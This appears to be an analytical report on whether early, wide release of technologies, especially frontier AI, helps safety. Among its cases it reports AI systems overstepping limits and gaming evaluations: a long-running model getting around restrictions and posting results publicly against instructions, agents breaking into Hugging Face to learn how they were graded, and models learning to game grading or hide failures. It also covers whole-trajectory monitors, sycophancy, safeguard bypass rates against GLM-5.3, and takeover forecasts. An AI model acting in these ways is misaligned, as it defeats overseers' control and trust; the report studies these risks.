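Americans adopted payment cards, a risky technology, early but were late to adopt the chip that protects the cards. Someone who waits to adopt a risky technology gives criminals nothing to attack. But people who already use the technology stay exposed while they wait to adopt a protection, and they become more attractive targets as others protect themselves. Evidence that latecomers to a technology are safer is therefore no reason for its existing users to delay a protection.

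South Korea adopted both the technology and its protection early, then found the protection hard to replace. The chip standard for bank cards has lasted better, probably because many countries shared it and banks replace cards every few years. A bank can issue a better chip when the old card expires, without asking customers to change how they pay.

### Internet protocols without authentication

Some early design choices still constrain early and late adopters alike. The engineers who designed the internet's basic protocols, the rules by which computers exchange data, were mostly connecting researchers who trusted one another. The email protocol of 1982 let a sender put any return address on a message, and phishers still exploit this. Networks also exchange information about which internet addresses they can reach, and the original protocol for this has no way to check whether the information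 is true. In February 2008 a Pakistani telecom company tried to block YouTube within Pakistan by announcing a false route to it. Networks abroad accepted the false route, and much of the world lost access to YouTube for about two hours.

Web pages originally travelled without encryption, so anyone on the same network could read or alter them. Most sites now offer encrypted connections, but in January 2024 only 27.4% required browsers to use them, according to figures that Yun and colleagues cite. On the remaining sites, an attacker who controls a café's wifi may be able to make a browser use the unencrypted version.

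Late adopters can't avoid this lock-in, because they must use the same protocols as everyone else for the internet to be useful to them. A country that came online in 2010 got the same email and routing protocols as one that came online in 1990. Engineers have since added ways to check who sent a message or announced a route, but each network's protection depends partly on what others do. For example, a network that checks routes can reject a false one only if the owner of the addresses has registered the correct route.

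## What has deployment taught AI developers and their customers so far?

People have had more than forty years to find out what the designers of email got wrong, but frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose systems of the day) has a much shorter record. OpenAI first gave outsiders access to GPT-3 in 2020, and most organisations that use such systems began after ChatGPT appeared in November 2022. OpenAI has published fairly detailed accounts of what it learned from deployment. Most of the evidence on what customers have learned comes from surveys.

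### Misuse of GPT-3

OpenAI built its first defences for GPT-3 largely around the political disinformation it expected, but it also found medical spam and racist role-play. In the propaganda campaigns it knew about, people had written long misleading texts by hand, so it capped the length of the text GPT-3 could produce. A pilot study then showed that the cap had little effect on how often people broke the rules. OpenAI came to think that short posts amplifying a message might be the greater danger.

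OpenAI also found that academic tests of language models were a poor guide to the problems it was seeing. Some covered only a narrow topic, such as gender bias about occupations, and others used multiple-choice questions, which customers rarely ask. The company built its own tests, along with programs that detect banned content. It then used those programs to filter the training text for later models.

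OpenAI learned from how people used GPT-3, and customers of its later models benefited whether or not they had used GPT-3 themselves. But OpenAI listed its changes without giving figures for how common misuse was before and after, so we can't tell how much the changes helped.

### The flattering update to ChatGPT

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, and made it sycophantic. It flattered people, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. About 500 million people used ChatGPT each week at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

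OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the company began releasing the update on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday it had seen enough feedback to change the model's standing instructions, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

OpenAI's tests missed a fault that became obvious after three days of public use, but this is weaker evidence for learning by deploying than it seems, because OpenAI already had most of the information it needed. Its own guidelines discouraged sycophancy, its staff had been discussing the risk for some time, and some expert testers said before the launch that the model felt slightly off. But OpenAI had no test that measured sycophancy. Von Hippel and Tyre likewise found that, for many of the surprises in the factory machines they studied, most of the information needed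 was already available.

OpenAI had first tried the update in an A/B test, in which a small number of users got the new version while others kept the old one, and the company compared their reactions. Users seemed to like the new version, so OpenAI released it despite its testers' doubts, a decision it later called "the wrong call". Staged release failed here because OpenAI was measuring whether people liked the answers, and people often like flattery. A larger trial with the same measure would probably have failed too.

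User feedback may also have contributed to the fault. In this update, OpenAI added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of ChatGPT's answers. It thinks that such ratings can favour agreeable answers, and that the update's changes together weakened the signal that had limited sycophancy. A developer can learn about safety from users' reactions only if users can recognise when a pleasant answer is not a good one.

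Afterwards OpenAI promised to test for sycophancy, to block launches over such problems, and to consider an extra trial with volunteers who give direct feedback. A few thousand volunteers could probably have found the fault, so the company didn't need to expose hundreds of millions of people to find it. But a small trial might not have revealed, as the wide release did, that far more people were asking ChatGPT for deeply personal advice than a year earlier, which made flattery more dangerous than OpenAI had assumed.

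### The long-running model

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a much narrower trial. The company had built a model that could work alone on a problem for very long periods, and had used it to disprove a well-known conjecture in geometry. It then allowed limited, monitored use of the model inside the company.

When earlier models ran into a restriction, they stopped and went back to the user. This model often kept trying, and sometimes found a way around it. In other cases, each step looked acceptable but the steps together led to something nobody would have approved. OpenAI's existing tests had not revealed these failures.

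OpenAI paused access and turned the failures into new tests. It found that its models were worse at remembering instructions during long tasks, and trained the new model to remember them better. It also added a monitor that reviews the whole sequence of actions, whereas many safety controls check one action at a time. The monitor can pause the work until the user has looked at it. OpenAI also gave users better tools for inspecting what the model had done.

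OpenAI checked the monitor by replaying a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and the company judged those they missed to be minor. It restored limited access, and by 20 July it had seen no serious evasion of the safeguards in several weeks.

This account is more convincing than the earlier two because OpenAI checked whether its changes had worked. But it checked them on situations it already knew about, and a new kind of failure would be a harder test. Several weeks without a detected failure are reassuring only if the monitor would have noticed a new kind.

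OpenAI says the episode "reinforced the value of iterative deployment", but the lesson came from narrow use. OpenAI was watching the sessions, the users were inside the company, and it could withdraw the model without cutting off any customers. A broad release might have exposed more failures, but each would have been harder to contain. Even in the narrow trial, the model was once told to share its results only inside the company but also posted them publicly. The results were harmless, but outsiders had begun using them before OpenAI took the post down.

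The lesson is also public now, so a developer building its first long-running model next year can start with a monitor of this kind without first experiencing the failures that prompted it.

### Early and late developers

If releasing early makes developers better at safety, those that started first should be ahead by now. The *AI Safety Index* (2026) allows a rough check. It comes from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology. A panel of seven experts graded nine companies using 37 indicators, including how they test for dangerous abilities and protect whistleblowers. Scores run from 0 (F) to 4.3 (A+).

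| Company | Winter 2025 | Summer 2026 | Score in 2026 | Answered the institute's survey in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | C+ | 2.66 | Yes |
| OpenAI | C+ | C | 2.28 | Yes |
| Google DeepMind | C | C | 2.01 | Yes |
| Meta | D | D+ | 1.32 | Yes |
| Z.ai | D | D− | 0.88 | Yes |
| Alibaba Cloud | D− | D− | 0.87 | No |
| xAI | D | F | 0.65 | No |
| DeepSeek | D | F | 0.47 | No |
| Mistral | Not rated | F | 0.33 | No |

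The three companies with failing grades all started in 2023, after ChatGPT's release. They could have copied older companies' published safety practices, but evidently didn't copy enough to satisfy the panel. This suggests that late developers don't automatically learn from early ones. Among the top scorers, however, Anthropic scored higher than OpenAI despite releasing its first model later.

The last column of the table shows why these grades are weak evidence about experience. The five companies that answered the survey took the top five places. xAI had answered in previous years but did not this time, and it fell from fourth place to seventh. The institute relies mainly on what companies disclose, and acknowledges that it struggles to distinguish a secretive company from a careless one. Older companies may score higher only because they have had more time to document their practices.

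The companies' grades also didn't improve with experience. Between the two editions, one grade rose, three stayed the same and four fell. The institute had added a panel member and indicators for serious incidents and military use, which may explain some of the falls. But the panel also criticised Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta for weakening earlier promises to pause on their own if their systems became too dangerous. Some of them had made pausing depend on what competitors do. So a developer may become less willing to act on the risks even as it learns more about them.

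The panel gave its lowest grades for existential safety, which covers plans for controlling future systems that match or exceed human abilities. Fortune (2025) reported that every company got a D or an F for this in the winter edition, and the same was true in the summer. Deploying today's systems has not yet given companies a plan for much more powerful ones that convinces this panel.

Anthropic came closest to testing the effect of waiting. It trained the first version of its model Claude in the spring of 2022 and used it for safety research instead of releasing it, according to Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety*. Chief executive Dario Amodei feared that a release would start a race between developers. Perrigo reports in *Inside Anthropic* that ChatGPT came out about three months after Amodei decided to hold Claude back. Anthropic then released Claude in March 2023.

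NDTV reported that Amodei has since said that the world "probably" gained a few months and that Anthropic probably gave up the lead in consumer AI. He told Perrigo that he suspected the decision was right but that it was "not totally clear-cut".

Anthropic waited to release Claude and still earned the highest safety grade, but it wasn't much of a late adopter. It released Claude less than four months after ChatGPT, having studied the model internally in the meantime. Amodei and six senior colleagues had also worked at OpenAI until late 2020, so they brought some of OpenAI's experience with them, including the first months of GPT-3's release.

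With only two companies to compare, chance alone would put the later one ahead half the time. The other seven don't help much, because they differ from OpenAI and from each other in their wealth, their country's laws and their founders' attitudes to risk. Researchers studying hospitals could match each adopter with a similar hospital that had waited, but no company similar to OpenAI waited five years. The companies also hire each other's staff and read each other's research, so their results would not be independent even in a much larger sample.

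### What IBM's breach reports can show

AI developers have enough customers for statistical study, but the best-known figures cover only customers who have suffered a breach. IBM, which sells AI and security products, sponsors the Ponemon Institute, a research firm, to study breached organisations each year. IBM's *13% Of Organizations Reported Breaches Of AI Models Or Applications* (2025) covers 600 organisations breached between March 2024 and February 2025, and its *One in Four Malicious Breaches are AI-Enabled* (2026) covers 602 breached in the following twelve months.

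The table adds 2026 figures from Security Management's *Threat Actors Embrace AI* (2026) and *Governing at Machine Speed* (2026). Access controls limit who can use an AI system and what data it can reach. A governance policy sets out which AI tools staff may use and how.

| Breached organisations | 2025 report | 2026 report |
|---|---|---|
| Had a breach of their own AI models or applications | 13% | 21% |
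| Lacked proper AI access controls, among those with such a breach | 97% | 92% |
| Had no AI governance policy in place | 63% | 68% |
| Required approval from the IT department before deploying AI | 45% | 38% |

The only improvement was among organisations that had an AI breach, where the share without proper controls fell from 97% to 92%. Chance could easily produce a change of that size, because only about 2 of roughly 78 such organisations had proper controls in the first year and about 10 of roughly 126 in the second.

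Governance seems to have got worse. If IBM put the question about IT approval to the whole sample, the fall from 45% to 38% is larger than chance would usually produce, while the rise from 63% to 68% is borderline. Each report covers only organisations that had a breach that year, so neither comparison follows the same organisations over time. An organisation that wrote a good policy in 2025 and then avoided a breach would not appear in the second report. Still, if customers in general were learning quickly from use, we would expect some sign of it in these figures.

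*The Security Cost of Intelligence* (2026) presents an economic model of a firm deploying AI, in which the firm's security burden can grow faster than its gains if its governance lags behind the AI's capability. The model assumes that the firm decides together how much AI to deploy and how much to spend on defence, which the paper describes as normal practice. IBM figures reported by Security Management make that doubtful. Fewer than half of the organisations required IT approval, and only 19% coordinated the work of their governance and security teams.

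Because the sample contains only breached organisations, it can't show how likely an organisation that uses AI is to have a breach. Suppose 200 organisations had breaches of their AI last year. If 2,000 organisations used AI, the breach rate was 10%, but if 20,000 used it, the rate was 1%. The rise from 13% to 21% could likewise reflect wider use of AI rather than greater risk for those who use it. If the share of organisations with AI systems had grown from 40% to 65% over the year, that growth alone would have produced about the same rise.

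The 97% figure is also less damning than it seems, because most organisations lacked these controls whether or not attackers had reached their AI. IBM's *AI‑powered adversaries and the enterprise risk challenge* (2026) reports that only 40% of the organisations used access controls on their AI models and data. In a sample of 602, that is about 241 organisations, of which at most about 10 (4%) had an AI breach despite proper controls. Of the other 361, about 116 (32%) had one. Controls therefore seem to matter, though the real gap is probably smaller, because some organisations may have judged their controls inadequate only after an attacker got past them.

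The two most common causes of these breaches, at 27% each, were badly configured cloud services and compromised connections, applications or plug-ins. Capital One's 2019 breach also began with a badly configured cloud system, and other organisations have had years to learn from it. Adopters of AI seem to be repeating mistakes that adopters of the cloud made.

Other weaknesses came from suppliers. *Governing at Machine Speed* reports that in March 2026 attackers hid malicious code in two versions of LiteLLM, a free tool that connects programs to AI models. They collected login details from thousands of organisations before anyone noticed. The tool was present in about 36% of cloud environments. Years of experience with AI would have done little to protect an organisation from the attack.

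Employees also adopt AI without telling their employers, a practice the industry calls shadow AI. Such tools played a part in 43% of security incidents in the 2026 report, more than double the share a year earlier, according to Cybersecurity Dive (2026). An organisation whose staff paste customer records into an unapproved chatbot is an early adopter even if it never meant to be, and it can't learn much from a deployment it doesn't know about.

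IBM's figures are more encouraging about AI as a defence. In 2026, breaches cost organisations that used AI and automation extensively for security $1.93 million less on average, when the overall average was $4.99 million. But these organisations may also have more security staff and better backups, so the software may not explain the whole difference. The comparison also covers only the cost of breaches, not whether AI prevented any. The advantage didn't grow with another year of use. The saving was already $1.9 million in 2025, and the time saved in finding and containing a breach fell from 80 days to 65, according to eSecurity Planet's *IBM 2026 Cost of a Data Breach Report*.

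Warnings may have moved organisations more than their own breaches did. In the main 2026 study, 64% planned to spend more on security after their breach. Ponemon questioned 456 of the same organisations again in May 2026, after news that the latest AI models could find and exploit vulnerabilities by themselves, and 85% planned to spend more because of what such models could do. Organisations may not carry out their plans, and those that answered twice may be the more security-minded ones. Still, the result suggests that customers can learn from a demonstration of danger without first suffering the harm.

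### Customers who were followed more closely

Anthropic has studied how people's use of Claude Code, a version of its model that writes and runs software, changes with experience. Users can approve each action or let the model proceed automatically. New users chose full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions and experienced users in over 40%, according to a summary of Anthropic's findings posted by CFA UK. Experienced users also interrupted the model more often.

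Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code* takes the rise in interruptions as a sign that users get better at judging when to step in. That may be right, but users who no longer approve each action have to interrupt to object, so interruptions would probably rise even if users had learned nothing. Experienced users are also those who liked the product enough to stay. To show that they had become safer, Anthropic would have to compare how often the model did something harmful or unwanted in their sessions and in new users' sessions.

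*Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (2026) comes closer to a proper test. In Project Glasswing, Anthropic gave selected firms early access to a model unusually good at finding vulnerabilities. The paper compared 13 of these firms with 267 Chinese firms between October 2025 and September 2026. The Glasswing firms disclosed more vulnerabilities after the project began, and the additional ones were not just minor flaws.

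Outside researchers also reported more flaws to these firms, but the number found by the firms' own security teams rose much more. This suggests that access to the model helped the firms find new flaws, rather than that they were just publishing a backlog of known ones. Anyone who installs the resulting fixes also benefits, even without access to the model.

Before the project, the average Glasswing firm disclosed about fifty times as many vulnerabilities as the average Chinese firm, so the two groups' numbers might not have followed the same trend without it. The study also counts flaws found, not attacks prevented. Like OpenAI's trial of its long-running model, Glasswing is evidence about restricted access, since Anthropic chose who could use its model.

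### British businesses

The British government's survey avoids the main problem with IBM's data because it includes businesses with and without breaches. DSIT first asked about AI in the 2025/2026 edition. Of the 2,112 businesses surveyed, 21% had adopted some AI tools, 4% were adopting them and 6% were actively considering it. Of these three groups combined, 24% had measures to manage AI's security risks, 38% planned to introduce some within a year, and 31% had no plans to.

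The 24% figure understates the share of actual users who had taken precautions, because businesses that are only considering AI have little reason to have any yet. Businesses using or considering AI make up 31% of all businesses, so those with measures make up about 7%. Even if all of that 7% had already adopted AI, only about 35% of adopters would have had measures in place.

Some businesses were deliberately delaying AI adoption. A small utilities firm told DSIT's interviewers that it was in no hurry, and that its only AI was a tightly restricted chatbot on its website. Others wanted clearer regulation first. If these businesses adopt AI in a few years, they will be the late adopters needed for a proper comparison with early adopters.

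DSIT's report gives breach rates by business size and sector, but not by AI use. DSIT asked the same businesses about breaches and AI use, so it could publish that comparison. The sample contains perhaps 440 adopters, enough to detect a difference of about seven or eight percentage points. The comparison would have to allow for size, because 45% of large businesses had adopted AI and large businesses report more breaches anyway. If DSIT also asked each business when it first adopted AI, later editions could compare early and late adopters after the same number of years of use.

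## Does this history support releasing frontier AI early and widely?

A fair comparison of early and late adopters of AI is still years away, but developers have to decide now how widely to release each new model. The argument for releasing early and widely has six premises:

1. Use reveals failures that testing misses.
2. Someone who sees a failure can fix it.
3. The fix reaches everyone who needs it.
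4. The harm done before then is tolerable.
5. The next system is similar enough for the lessons to carry over.
6. Wide use teaches things that limited use can't.

The argument depends on all six. If people learned nothing extra from wide use, for instance, they could learn the same lessons at less risk from a trial with a small group.

### Does use reveal failures?

Using a technology often reveals failures that tests miss. *AI as Normal Technology*, an April 2025 essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute, describes a tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The tool did well in internal tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. Hospitals could discover this because they eventually learned which patients had sepsis. Security flaws are harder to notice. The control system EPICS worked normally for decades despite serious flaws.

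AI models add a difficulty that older software didn't have, because a model may learn to behave well only when someone is checking. Forbes Australia reported in November 2026 that Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI from human feedback, worries that training rewards models for high scores rather than for helping people, and that they are learning to game the grading. If so, a developer could see fewer failures each year only because its models were getting better at hiding them.

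So far, some of the worst AI behaviour has been easy to spot. During tests in 2026, hundreds of OpenAI's agents (AI programs that carry out tasks by themselves) got onto the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, to find out how OpenAI was grading them. Kapoor and Narayanan, who also wrote the 2025 essay, find this somewhat reassuring in *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents* (2026), because the behaviour became widely known while such agents were still far from causing serious harm and bad at covering their tracks.

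That is fair, but nobody knows how many agents covered their tracks well. The incident is also weak support for early release, because it happened while OpenAI was testing the agents. Kapoor and Narayanan concede that they had paid too little attention to risks that arise before wide deployment. In *With Mythos, a Fable as Old as Time*, Thallam (2026) blames recent failures of this kind on faulty testing environments and argues that security standards from years ago would have prevented them. If that is right, developers could have learned how to prevent these failures by reading existing standards.

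### Who can fix an AI model, and who gets the fix?

A programmer who forgot to limit the length of file names can add the limit, but no single line of code makes an AI model flatter people, because its behaviour depends on billions of numbers that the developer sets by training. The developer can restore an older version, change the model's standing instructions, train it further, or add a filter or monitor around it. These methods can work, but it is hard to tell whether they removed the problem or only the examples people thought to check. OpenAI's cap on the length of GPT-3's answers seemed sensible but did little to stop misuse.

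Getting a fix to users is easier for AI than for most older technologies if the model runs on its developer's servers. After an update made ChatGPT flatter users, OpenAI restored the earlier version in about a day, whereas a new version of Android took almost a year to reach half of Android phones.

Downloadable models are much worse than Android in this respect. The developer can't recall a model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour) once people have copied them. Most phone owners would welcome a security update, but a criminal using a downloaded model has good reason to keep the version with the weakest safeguards.

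Z.ai's GLM-5.3 is a downloadable model that can build complete cyberattacks by itself. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) found that simple techniques got past its safeguards in 64% to 100% of simulated tests. The researchers work for Anthropic, a competitor of Z.ai, and report that the same techniques failed against Anthropic's protected models. Even if their assessment of GLM-5.3 is too harsh, Z.ai can't add better safeguards to copies that people have already downloaded.

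Other fixes depend on organisations that build products around AI. In 2024 Anthropic introduced the Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting AI assistants to other computer systems. Matthews (2026), in *Security flaws in Anthropic tech 'exposed by ethical hackers'*, reports that the security firm Alt Security found dozens of flaws in software built on the standard. Developers had released fixes for the five flaws the firm had made public, but many of the others had not been fixed. Researchers often hold back a flaw until there is a fix, so this doesn't prove that publicity speeds up repairs. But it shows that Anthropic can improve its own model every month while its customers' other software stays vulnerable.

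### Glasswing and the shortage of people to fix flaws

Anthropic launched Project Glasswing on 7 April 2026 to give cyber defenders a head start. The company's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model that could build sophisticated cyberattacks from start to finish without human help. Anthropic expected other models to gain the same ability, so it gave Mythos only to selected companies and open-source developers, who could use it to find and fix flaws in important software. Fasano and colleagues credit the project with finding more than 10,000 vulnerabilities.

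The head start was short. A timeline in *Open Language Models* (Lambert, 2026) dates the release of GLM-5.3 to August, about four months after Glasswing launched.

Anthropic also searches open-source software itself, reports flaws to the maintainers who look after each program, and publishes a ledger of the results. By 2 November it had found 37,966 possible flaws, of which the ledger listed 7,349. Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*, describes a critical review by Patrick Garrity of the security firm VulnCheck, who sorted them as follows:

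| Status in the ledger | Flaws |
|---|---|
| Reported to maintainers, not marked fixed | 4,866 |
| Marked fixed | 217 |
| Not yet reported to maintainers | 193 |
| Duplicates | 1,654 |
| Withdrawn | 419 |

VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) adds that Anthropic found almost 12,000 more possible flaws between early September and early November, but marked only 15 more as fixed. It also reports that attackers had exploited only two of the 442 catalogued vulnerabilities credited to Anthropic. The flaws may have been of little use to attackers, or maintainers may have fixed them in time.

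The figure of 217 undercounts the repairs. KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026) points out that Anthropic's own dashboard counts 629 flaws for which maintainers have published a fix, including cases where they never answered the report. Neither figure covers what partners such as Microsoft and Cisco fixed privately in their own products. The comparison is also a little unfair to the maintainers, because 63% of the entries were added to the ledger after 8 September, leaving them less than two months to deal with those flaws.

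Even so, the 629 repaired flaws are only about 12% of the 5,087 that Anthropic says it has reported to maintainers. Maintainers have fixed about three a day since the launch, and at that pace the rest would take another four years. Anthropic has moved much faster on its own systems, where it says it has fixed more than 18,000 security issues, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says It Fixed More Than 18,000 Internal Security Issues* (2026). Many of those issues may be minor, but Anthropic also has paid staff and doesn't need outside permission to change its own systems.

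A simple formula shows why finding more flaws may not help. The number that defenders fix before attackers catch up is the smaller of

F and r × H

where F is the number of flaws they find, r is the number they can fix in a month and H is the head start in months. Suppose defenders find 1,000 flaws, can fix 100 a month and have a four-month head start. They will fix 400. If they find another 1,000, they will still fix 400, but if they double the number of people making repairs, they will fix 800.

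Finding more flaws can still help if it lets maintainers fix the worst ones first. But KIberblick cites an analysis in which Claude rated 91.5% of flaws high or critical in severity, while maintainers rated only 51.3% that severe. Maintainers therefore have to do much of the sorting themselves, which leaves less time for repairs.

Software projects differ enormously in how many flaws they can fix. *Myths in R2Land* (pancake, 2026) reports that Firefox's developers released 271 fixes for flaws found with Mythos after more than 100 people had worked on them for about two months. By contrast, pancake maintains radare2 alone, as a hobby. The program, which is used to take other software apart, has more than a million lines of code. One night in October, Anthropic's scanning service for open-source projects sent 372 reports, each with a way to reproduce the flaw, and pancake found no false alarms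 among them. The project's rules call for fixing known vulnerabilities within 24 hours.

Daniel Stenberg, the maintainer of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, had a worse experience. He received 45 reports from Anthropic and examined 34. According to Poireault, 19 were not vulnerabilities and six were real but minor. Checking reports is slow for Anthropic too. In October it had more than 29,000 possible flaws and had manually reviewed about 6,000, so it began sending unchecked reports to maintainers who asked for them.

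AI could eventually make many of the repairs as well. In *Frontier Models' Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D*, Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet asked two leading models to repair six serious flaws in a range of simulated situations. The models rarely succeeded completely. They often blocked only some of the ways to exploit a flaw, or added code that passed the tests without removing the cause. The study began in May 2026 and newer models may do better, but a maintainer would still have to check their work.

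Meanwhile, maintainers are getting less time to fix flaws. Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) announces that from January 2027 the company will normally wait 30 days instead of 90 before publishing a serious flaw. The company reasons that if one model can find a flaw, another increasingly will, so keeping the flaw secret no longer protects anyone for long. It will suggest a fix where it can and allow more time for software that is hard to update, such as critical infrastructure. If a project can't meet the shorter deadline, attackers may read about a flaw before anyone has repaired it.

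Early access therefore helps defenders who have enough people to act on it. Those who don't would probably benefit more from money for repairs than from many more bug reports. OpenSSL recovered after Heartbleed partly because outsiders paid for four full-time developers.

### How much harm is tolerable while people learn?

Most of the harm in the earlier cases was recoverable. Capital One paid its fine and kept using the cloud, and Estonians updated their identity cards. But the people harmed, such as patients whose records hospitals lost, had often not chosen to take the risk. Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute made a similar complaint about OpenAI in 2025, calling its approach "reckless experimenting on the public" (Nolan, 2025, *OpenAI's ex-policy lead accuses the company of 'rewriting' its AI safety history*).

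AI researchers disagree about how much harm cyberattacks will cause. In autumn 2026 Nathan Lambert, who studies open models, argued that the world would have been more or less fine if Mythos had been downloadable in April. He thought there would have been more attacks, but that the change would have looked "more like an acceleration than a step change in risk". More than a month after GLM-5.3 became available, he saw little public evidence of disaster.

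"Black October", a rush of critical vulnerability disclosures and reported hacks, followed. In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Lambert (2026) largely stands by the argument but admits he is nervous about it. The quiet first month was never strong evidence. Defenders may have used their head start to fix the most dangerous flaws, in which case releasing Mythos in April would have been worse than releasing GLM-5.3 in August. Attackers may also have needed time to learn to use the new model, as they do with new software.

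In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (2025), Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, offered a plan for this kind of danger. The plan starts from two trends. Training the most advanced models keeps getting more expensive, but matching any given level of ability rapidly gets cheaper. Governments could perhaps keep track of the few companies that can build the most advanced models. But to stop everyone else from reaching a fixed level of ability, such as being able to help a novice attack a power grid, they would need increasingly intrusive surveillance, and would eventually fail.

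Toner proposes preparing for a dangerous AI ability in the time between its first appearance in a model and its wide availability, which she calls an adaptation buffer. Power companies could improve their security in that time, and health authorities could stockpile protective equipment or expand disease monitoring. Developers can lengthen the buffer by delaying open releases, and researchers can do so by predicting dangerous abilities earlier.

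*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) makes a related case. It divides adaptation into avoiding harmful uses, defending against them and remedying the damage. For a hospital facing cyberattacks, police action might prevent some, prompt patching would stop others, and good backups would limit the damage from the rest.

Most of the earlier successes were adaptations of this kind. Estonia could repair its cards because it had already built a way for people to update them from home, and Britain controlled new kinds of card fraud partly because it collected good data. But these preparations took years, and Glasswing's buffer lasted about four months. Toner accepts that adaptation may fail if AI advances very fast. She also excludes from her argument the danger that AI systems escape human control, because people have no experience with machines more capable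 than they are.

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, are more hopeful about the time available. They expect AI's abilities to keep improving quickly but think the speed of human and organisational change will limit how fast AI transforms society. They want to reform institutions and make resilience, which they call the most neglected defence, central to managing AI's risks. They also expect highly capable models to remain widely available, so a defence that depends on keeping such models secret would not last.

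The older record supports their view that organisations change slowly. More than fifteen years after Operation Aurora, most large organisations still rely on passwords or other shared secrets. But slow change is reassuring only if it also slows the people causing harm. A criminal gang can start using a new model within days, while a hospital may need six months to install a patch.

There is the least room for trial and error if Christiano is right. At the Hinton Lectures in Toronto in November 2026, he said there was "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years", according to Forbes Australia. By comparison, Amazon took five years to turn on by default the protection prompted by the Capital One breach. If people lost control of their AI systems, they might also be unable to use what they had learned.

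The history of breaches can't confirm or refute this forecast, because none of the older technologies could have taken over anything. But even a much smaller chance of irreversible harm than the forecast gives weakens the case for learning from failures, which depends on people getting another try.

### Does the next model resemble this one?

OpenAI argues that models have grown steadily more useful, which lets the world adjust to a modest improvement with each release. Holding models back also has risks. If a company kept its models private for five years, then released the latest one, schools, courts and security teams would have to adapt to five years of progress at once, and the company would have no experience of how people misuse such systems.

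Robert Trager of the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative told Fortune that iterative deployment works best when releases are very frequent and the changes between them are minor. He was not convinced that this describes OpenAI, because some of its new systems could differ significantly from earlier ones. OpenBSD came much closer, since each release kept most of the previous one's code and most repairs carried over automatically. No comparable measure exists for AI models, and OpenAI's experience in 2026 was discouraging, because its existing tests missed the ways its long-running model got around restrictions.

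Progress can also be steady on average but sudden in one area. Kapoor and Narayanan, who generally see AI progress as continuous, say they underestimated how quickly AI could improve in fields such as cybersecurity because they had given too little weight to how uneven its abilities are. A company that had learned a lot about offensive chatbot answers in 2025 would have been poorly prepared in April 2026 for a model that could build cyberattacks.

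Even small changes cause trouble if they come too fast. According to Lambert's timeline, Z.ai released successive GLM models in February, June and August 2026. Hospitals that moved to cloud storage had more breaches for some years before the risk fell. A hospital that took as long to learn to use an AI model safely would be several models behind by the time it finished.

Some lessons should still carry over. A hospital that has learned to limit an AI system's access, log its actions and switch it off quickly can do the same with the next model. These lessons are mostly about the organisation and its other systems, and a hospital could learn many of them from the history of cloud computing without deploying any AI.

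### Wide release or staged release?

The value of wide use depends partly on how rare the failures are. If a failure happens in a fraction p of sessions, the chance of seeing it at least once in n sessions is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

A trial of 10,000 sessions will almost certainly include a failure that happens once in 1,000 sessions, but it has only a 1% chance of including one that happens once in a million. The developer would need about three million sessions for a 95% chance of seeing the rarer failure.

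Wide use therefore reveals some things that a small trial can't. But if each of ChatGPT's 500 million weekly users had one session, a one-in-a-million failure would happen about 500 times in a week, while a trial with 0.6% of those users would probably have found it. The formula also assumes that someone recognises the failure. OpenAI's trial of the flattering update included many failures, but the company interpreted users' approval as a good sign.

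Staged release is a compromise that keeps most of the benefit. A developer can give access first to its own staff, then to trusted outsiders, then to a small share of the public, widening it only after fixing the problems found so far. The early groups should be varied, because a trial can miss problems that arise only in uses its participants don't try. In von Hippel and Tyre's study, the factory sent the machine's designers only green circuit boards, so the machine failed on yellow ones.

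People still disagree about whether OpenAI was wise to release GPT-2 in stages, which few developers had done before. In February 2019 it held back the full model for fear of misuse and gave a few news outlets limited access to a demonstration. It later released a partial version, and the full model some months after that. Many researchers thought the company had exaggerated the danger. OpenAI links its caution to the discontinuous view of AI, which it has since given up.

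Miles Brundage, who used to lead OpenAI's policy research and was closely involved in the GPT-2 release, rejected this account in March 2025. According to Nolan, he said that none of the caution depended on expecting a sudden leap. OpenAI had released the model in steps and shared what it learned at each one, so he considered the release an early example of iterative deployment.

Brundage was more concerned about the burden of proof for future models. He thought OpenAI's version of the story implied that "you need overwhelming evidence of imminent dangers" before holding anything back. GPT-2 turned out to be fairly harmless, but that doesn't show the caution was a mistake, since OpenAI could not be sure beforehand and the delay lasted only months. It makes sense to demand less evidence of danger before delaying a release that is hard to reverse. A company can withdraw a model it hosts if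 it has misjudged the risk, so it needs less evidence of safety than a company about to publish a model's weights.

Saxe (2026) argues for much wider access in *Restrictive AI cyber policy around both closed and open models makes us less safe*. Saxe's reasoning is that defenders far outnumber attackers, have more computing power and can check their software with AI before releasing it. In Saxe's view, serious attackers are unlikely to rely on a hosted model whose developer can watch and block them, and they can already download models that are only months behind. Restricting the best hosted models would therefore mostly hurt defenders.

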